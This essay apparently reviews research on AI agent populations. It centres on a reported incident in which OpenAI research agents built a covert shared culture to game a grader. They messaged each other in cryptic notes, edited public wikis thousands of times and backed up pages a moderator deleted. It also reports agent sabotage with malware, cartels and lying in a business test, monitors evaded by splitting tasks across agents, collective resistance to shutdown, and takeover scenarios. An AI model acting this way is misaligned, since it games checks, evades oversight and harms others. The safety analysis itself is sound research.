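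Shared training probably also made the culture easier to pass on. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed far too cryptic, perhaps because the writer and reader were copies of the same model with similar tasks. A mixed population might have needed longer messages and made more mistakes.

A second group of OpenAI's agents raises the same question. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents working on web research exchanged thousands of messages on public sites between May and early July, mostly to share answers before their time ran out. On one site they made about 13,000 edits in a week. When a moderator began deleting their pages, they made backup copies. Willison suggests that so many agents found the same site because training may have put knowledge of it into the weights. He had no confirmation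 from OpenAI.

Testing the research model alone might therefore have revealed part of the problem in advance. An evaluator could have given one instance an impossible task and a place to leave notes, then watched whether it looked for other agents. This test would not have predicted the dossier, the rules or the material that a different model later picked up.

### What the agents' words can show

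The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, warns against reading too much into the agents' written reasoning. Studies have found that models sometimes write plausible reasons that have little to do with how they reached an answer. Models are also trained on many stories about rebellious machines, and text that mentions AI can prompt them to write in the same style. An agent that writes that it is sacrificing itself for the collective may be imitating science fiction more than explaining why it acted.

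Newport at first described the swarm as a few programs that had split their own work into parts. On 1 September he added a correction accepting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. He also noted reports that the company had tuned the model towards cooperation, which might make the messages less surprising.

His warning most weakens the claims that agents were excited, loyal or altruistic, because those depend heavily on what the agents wrote. It has less effect on the evidence that mailboxes and signatures spread, because investigators could count the mailboxes and check the signatures against the published keys. It also has less effect on the evidence that agents ran code another agent had posted.

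Rao objects that everyone involved told stories. The agents wrote in the language of teams and breakthroughs, and commentators then added more. Rao's main example is Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), which describes three secret civilisations, each rising from the ashes of the last, and compares the founder and its successor to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. One agent did leave its work to another, but the comparison also implies things such as ambition and a lifespan, for which there is no evidence. The image of ashes also fits the first transition poorly, because OpenAI had erased the messages and whatever survived was probably in the weights.

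Rao thinks the agents acquired "something resembling history", because later instances could interpret and build on what earlier ones had left. He also argues that the agents' stories influenced what they did, as the false belief about the grader shows. To distinguish between the explanations, he suggests giving many agents hard tasks and a safe shared space and seeing whether the same organisation appears. Researchers could then remove the stored memory but keep live messages, do the reverse, or tell each agent that the others are rivals.

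Another objection is that nothing evolved. Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, points out that the agents did not reproduce, so natural selection could not have produced their division of labour. But cultural evolution only requires selection among practices, and agents copied some practices while ignoring others. A more serious weakness in the case for cultural evolution is that the agents had little feedback on which practices worked, since nobody told them their scores. They spread the practices they found convenient or convincing. Selection by reward did occur during training, where OpenAI says agents were rewarded for successfully using unintended tools, but it changed the weights rather than the practices agents copied from each other.

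### What the investigators could not see

Three people carried out METR's investigation over three visits to OpenAI totalling six days. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, but saw only one transcript from before 7 July. The boards used during training and the events of 19 July were outside their scope, so the accounts of how culture passed between the three groups rely mostly on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says this removed no important information except where the report notes otherwise.

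The investigators' evidence is much better for the week they studied. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. This was far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the analysts may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The investigators could not run the internal research model, so they could not test their explanations on it.

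Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. Cotra later wrote, in a personal capacity, that the incident felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra thinks that within another six months, agents may be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Those agents could then draw in newer, more capable models and try to make them serve the group's interests.

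The percentage expresses how alarming the incident felt and is not a measurement. The July agents mostly tried to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had been trying to. The path Cotra describes also requires new models to inherit an older group's aims as well as its tools, which nobody has yet documented. The agents of 19 July took the tools, but they were working on the same kind of test and already had their own reasons to use them.

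## What tests of a single model can and cannot show about a population

The OpenAI incident is relevant to premise 4 of the argument for studying populations, which is that tests of one instance do not reveal what many instances will do. This premise is the most open to challenge, because many populations consist entirely of copies of a model that evaluators have already tested.

### Why testing one copy might be enough

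Copies of a model share its weights, so a developer who trains the model to be honest changes every copy at once, which no school or government can do for people. Large populations of copies are also likely to be common, because developers can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, urges researchers to look beyond single agents but grants that copies of one model are less likely to be misaligned with each other.

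The model's dispositions also determine what culture its copies will accept, because a note has no effect until an instance reads it and acts on it. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so cheating could not spread among its copies on that task. Chains of copied notes also tend to converge on the model's own bias, which training can change. A 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the risk of misaligned ideas spreading between agents is currently easy to reduce. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, who cites the study in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks this may only show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group.

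Finally, a population with a single goal might count as one agent. Evaluators could then assess its goal and capabilities as they would any other agent's.

These arguments don't account for context. An instance's behaviour depends on what it has read as well as on its weights, but most tests give it almost nothing to read. How much this matters depends on the population, as three thought experiments show.

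### A thousand copies with no shared memory

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model for its customers, and each copy starts fresh and passes nothing on to the others. The company can learn most of what it needs to know by testing single instances rather than groups, provided it runs enough tests. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 test tasks without doing it. Yet if each copy does ten tasks a day, the company should expect about one dangerous act every day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

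An average failure rate can hide how failures cluster. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each do one task a day. If the model fails at random in 1% of tasks, about ten copies fail every day. But if it fails whenever it encounters a certain kind of web page, and all the copies encounter one on the same day, there may be 99 days without failures and then one on which all thousand copies fail. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate such correlated failures, which a single feature of a shared website or codebase could trigger. Evaluators can still look for them by testing single instances, repeating each situation several times and checking whether the model always fails in it.

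Evaluators can predict some crowding by multiplying one agent's use of a shared resource by the number of agents. For example, someone who saw one of Anthropic's agents flood the job queue could have estimated what many agents would do to it.

Even copies that never communicate can do harm together if somebody else coordinates them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking jobs and give them to other instances. An instance that refuses every open request to help with espionage might still do one of these jobs. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors fail against this kind of attack if they examine each agent's record separately. To detect such a campaign, the company would have to look at the jobs together, even though its copies had no culture.

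### The same copies after a year of shared notes

Suppose the company gives its copies of the model a shared folder and keeps it for a year. New instances have the same weights that evaluators tested, but they read notes written after the tests.

An evaluator can measure how often one instance follows a bad note. A simple model of contagion shows why this is useful but not enough. Say that an instance that reads a note recommending a forbidden shortcut adopts it 2% of the time, and then writes a similar note of its own. If k later instances read each note, every adopter produces on average

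R = 0.02 × k

further adopters. With 20 readers per note, R is 0.4, and the first adopter leads on average to less than one further adoption before the habit dies out. With 100 readers, R is 2. The number of new adopters then doubles each round on average and passes 1,000 in the tenth. The model is equally resistant to the shortcut in both cases, and only the number of readers differs.

Tests of single instances can measure the 2% adoption rate, although it takes about 150 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one adoption. The number of readers has to come from the population's logs. The adoption rate would also change over time, since agents tend to conform to what many others do and early warnings make them more careful. Single-model research still has an important role. If better training cut the adoption rate from 2% to 0.5%, R would fall to 0.5 even with 100 readers, and the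 habit would die out.

An evaluator could also copy the folder, give it to a fresh instance and test that instance alone. This single-instance test would reveal many bad habits. However, the folder exists only after a population has written it, so a developer that wanted to run the test before releasing a model would first have to have a population write one, then repeat the test as the notes changed. Even then, one instance cannot show habits that need several agents, such as approving one another's work without reading it. Anderson similarly accepts that a test of one agent might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour, but denies that it could show how a wider swarm would evolve.

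### Models from rival companies

The third population also includes models from several rival companies. Each company can test its own model, but fixing one leaves the others unchanged, and nobody is responsible for testing the models together. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) distinguishes a population with one owner, such as the one at OpenAI, from agents that work for many people and organisations. Baronchelli writes that asking whether a single model behaves well "still matters, but it is the wrong size for this world". He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

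Bariach and Law use a hundred fishing boats to illustrate the problem. After a radio warning about whales, 90 captains turn back, some because they do not want to hurt the animals and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time.

The example shows why good behaviour might not last among agents that behave badly. It does not show that a group made up entirely of aligned agents can go wrong, because ten captains ignored the warning from the start. The other 90 behaved the same way on the first day but had different motives. A captain who fears a fine may start fishing once it is clear that nobody is fined, while one who cares about whales may not. An evaluator could tell them apart by testing each captain alone and saying that others had fished without being punished. But no such test would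 show whether the captains who care about whales can keep turning back, since that depends on what the others catch and whether owners replace captains who return without a catch.

Hammond and colleagues make a stronger case, because it doesn't depend on agents behaving badly. Two agents may each be perfectly aligned with their owners and still come into conflict if the owners want different things.

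Models from rival companies may be more alike than they appear. A failed training run is expensive, so companies have reason to copy methods that have already worked, and many organisations license somebody else's model. Tests of one model may then give some evidence about its competitors. But companies also adapt models to different jobs, and customers can give conflicting instructions to models that share a base.

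### Whether a population with one goal is one agent

Even copies of one model do not necessarily share a goal. Anthropic put Claude agents into a shared codebase with slightly different aims, such as converting the code to different programming languages. According to Anderson, the agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

Agents can also share a goal and a rule but act as a group in a way that most of them think is wrong. Suppose three copies of a model have to decide whether to release some software. They all follow the rule of releasing it only if the tests passed and a person approved it, but they disagree about the facts because they have read different records.

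| | Did the tests pass? | Did a person approve? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the two facts separately and then applies the rule, it releases the software, although two of its three members oppose the release. Every agent would pass a test of whether it follows the rule. The problem comes from how the group combines their judgements, which supports Bariach and Law's claim that a collection of aligned agents need not make an aligned collective. However, the example involves no culture, and the group could avoid the problem by voting on the release itself.

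Anderson cites a related result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that agents that each accept human correction can form a group that does not accept it. A hypothetical example is a group in which every agent lets people switch it off but also restarts any other agent that has stopped working. Each habit seems helpful, but together they would make the group hard to shut down.

Puzzles like the one in the table are familiar from the theory of group agency, which the philosopher Christian List helped to develop. In this theory, a company or a state can be an agent with its own goals. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) discuss with List whether the idea could explain multi-agent AI systems. If it does, the claim that a population with one goal is one agent is a reason to study populations, because the agent that matters would be the whole population and testing one member would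 not be enough to judge it.

### When no single model is at fault

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures into three kinds: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete. They warn that errors acceptable in one agent can compound across a network, and that a group may develop dangerous abilities or goals that no individual agent has.

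Tomašev and colleagues describe how general intelligence might arise from a patchwork of limited agents. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One finds company filings and news, one extracts the figures, one analyses the trends, and one directs the others and writes up the result. Together they can do a job that none of them could do alone. Such a network would be cheaper than using the best model for everything, and it could suddenly become generally intelligent if somebody introduced a better way of assigning tasks.

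*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Better message routing, better protocols or less noise can tip a group into coordination even if no agent changes, so tests of each agent's abilities would miss the shift. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) raises the concern that every member of a group could pass its alignment audit while the group has a general intelligence that no audit measured.

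Recent progress has weakened the case for such a patchwork. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025, most models could, by their account, handle only software tasks that take a person under three hours. A single agent with search and coding tools can now do all four jobs in their financial example. If single models keep gaining skills this fast, they may reach general intelligence before a network of narrower ones does. The point about coordination still holds, because a new way of organising strong agents could also add untested abilities.

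*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose nearly all their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, without a sudden gain in ability or a plot. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, spend and pay taxes. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%. If AI does most of the work, a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose to those that hand decisions to AI.

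This is a strong objection to relying only on tests of single models, because every model could pass. It also applies to laboratory tests of populations, because an experiment with a thousand agents and a shared folder cannot show what happens to wages, elections or tax revenue over twenty years.

### Whether selection favours selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that aligning some models would not be enough because competition would favour the others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to undergo natural selection, since companies will use different systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. One company might tell its AI "don't break the law" and another "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and more companies will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems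 will probably be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

Boudry and Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they argue that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and gentleness, and often kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. The outcome depends on what the breeders want, and AI developers currently decide which systems to copy. Developers can also plan large changes and borrow ideas from competitors, while blind evolution mostly works through small changes within separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

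Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition need not reward danger. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite commercial pressure. However, airline passengers bear the risk of a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. A company whose AI quietly breaks the law may profit while others suffer the harm. Safety then depends much more on regulation, which Boudry and Friederich accept may be harder for AI because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

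According to Boudry and Friederich, the objection that a selfish AI could pretend to be tame until its breeders stop watching assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. But they concede Hendrycks's conclusion if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control.

Their test is who controls reproduction, and the answer differs between models and culture. Developers decide which weights to copy, but agents often decide which notes to copy. A company could therefore have a domesticated model with a folder of notes that evolves outside human control. Agents can judge whether a method makes sense, but if the notes that get kept are those that get a task accepted fastest, the folder may still collect tricks that no developer would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about human culture, in which ideas that people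 copy without reflection can spread against those people's interests. Reviewing the notes would bring them back under human control.

Anderson suspects that selection will also make rogue groups more ambitious. Agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, and anything that removes groups will tend to spare those with the most persistent goals. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents began to seek help when they got stuck, as Anderson predicts, but the group only tried to get answers to its test.

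### Whether a variety of models makes the world safer

If copies share their faults, a world with many different models might be safer than a world with one. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist Ramez Naam prefers a future where nearly everyone has access to many models over one where a trustworthy group builds a single supremely powerful AI. Naam argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) proposes that people use their AI systems to check one another's. Naam would reconsider if convinced that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself.

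Two other articles support the same preference for different reasons. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes an argument that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, so people should rely on varied systems that correct one another. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* calls for specialised agents in fields such as surgery and engineering, each bound by the ethical code of its profession.

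If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both, but if they are copies that miss the same faults, 10% still get through. This is why Anderson recommends monitoring a group of models with a model from a different family.

Variety also makes it more likely that at least one model is bad. Suppose every model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. A world that uses one model then has a 5% chance that all its AI is misaligned. With ten independent models, there is almost no chance that all are misaligned, but a 40% chance that at least one is. Variety therefore makes the world safer if the other models can contain a bad one, but more dangerous if one bad model is enough for a catastrophe. A reader suggested the second possibility to Naam by imagining a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Real models are also not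 independent, because developers use similar methods.

*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. If one AI in ten truly cared about people, those AIs might strike a bargain on humanity's behalf. But Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods cannot produce such an AI even 10% of the time, so a thousand AIs would have a thousand strange goals. Whether variety helps therefore depends partly on how well developers can align a single model.

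Variety may also make a population more capable. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that mixed teams search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. In their example, early evidence seemed to favour excess acid as the cause of stomach ulcers and nearly ended research on bacteria, but a few dissenters continued that research and turned out to be right. A mixed population of agents might similarly be slower to accept a bad norm, but it might also be better at finding ways around safeguards.

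### What population studies would measure

The most direct test would measure how behaviour changes as many generations of instances share and add to the same notes. Researchers would start several identical populations, replace the instances regularly, and keep the notes. After one, ten and a hundred replacements, they would give a copy of the notes to a fresh instance and repeat the standard safety tests. A second set of populations would do the same work without keeping notes, to separate the effect of culture from the effect of the tasks.

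A different study would test how many agents it takes to change a group's norm, and how that number varies with the size of the group. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports that a thousand agents converged on one of two meaningless options. A safety study should use options that matter, such as reporting a fault or hiding it, and measure how many agents must hide faults before the rest change what they do.

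Researchers would also need to know what newcomers adopt. They could add to a group a fresh copy of the same model, a different model, and a copy told to resist a particular habit. They would record which habits each newcomer picked up and whether it kept them after moving to another group. It would be reassuring if a newcomer copied useful tools but ignored bad norms.

Removing the shared memory would help to locate the cause of a bad habit. The table shows what each result would suggest.

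| What researchers remove or replace | If the habit stops | If the habit continues |
|---|---|---|
| The shared notes | The notes were sustaining it | It may come from the instances' contexts, the weights or the task |
| The notes and all contexts | Something the instances had read was sustaining it | It probably comes from the weights or the task |
| The notes, the contexts and the model | If it had survived the previous step, the weights were probably important | The task or its rewards are the likeliest cause |

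Researchers would have to keep watching after each change, because a habit may stop and then return, as the use of message boards did at OpenAI.

Tomašev and colleagues propose measuring a group's abilities by the hardest task a team can complete that no member can complete alone, and by how often new partnerships between agents produce new abilities. They would also look for clusters of agents that stay in close contact, which might act as lasting "intelligence cores". Hammond and colleagues want studies of how well laboratory experiments on groups predict behaviour in real deployments, where a group might act differently.

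### What these studies would cost and what developers do now

Population studies take a lot of computation because a thousand agents that influence one another count as only one result on whether a group turns bad, while tests of a thousand separate copies give a thousand results. If 10% of populations turn bad, researchers need to run 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one do so. A population of 100 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second for a month, would produce about 13 billion tokens, and 29 such populations would produce about 376 billion. That is over 60 times what Anthropic's agents produced while checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and about 2,000 times the output of 1,000 one-hour tests of single agents at the same speed.

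Researchers can save money by using tests of single instances, like those of Flint and colleagues, to choose which populations to run. Evaluators might also estimate what a group can achieve by giving one agent more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord found that multiplying the number of agents by ten improved performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens (described in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). But a similar shortcut failed on both games where Park and colleagues tried it, so estimates from one agent would miss some of a group's abilities.

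The experiments are also risky because a realistic test gives agents tools, time and a chance to coordinate, which are the conditions that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Tomašev and colleagues would keep such agents off the open internet and have people check any output before it affects a real system. Stricter isolation makes a test safer but less like the world the agents will work in.

Developers still mostly test models one at a time. In August 2026 Anderson found only two sources of multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. One was Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Companies have a commercial reason to keep testing single models because, as Singer and Garzino Demo note, a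 high score on a single-model benchmark attracts press coverage, investment and staff.

The Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond and colleagues' report, which recommends testing for dangerous abilities in groups. In August, the foundation was recruiting researchers to work on such problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed controlled markets for agents, with four layers of defence: market design, safeguards on each agent, monitoring and regulation.

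Vending Bench Arena, a test with several agents, shows how the two kinds of testing can work together. Claude agents in the test lied to competitors, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared from every copy of the model.
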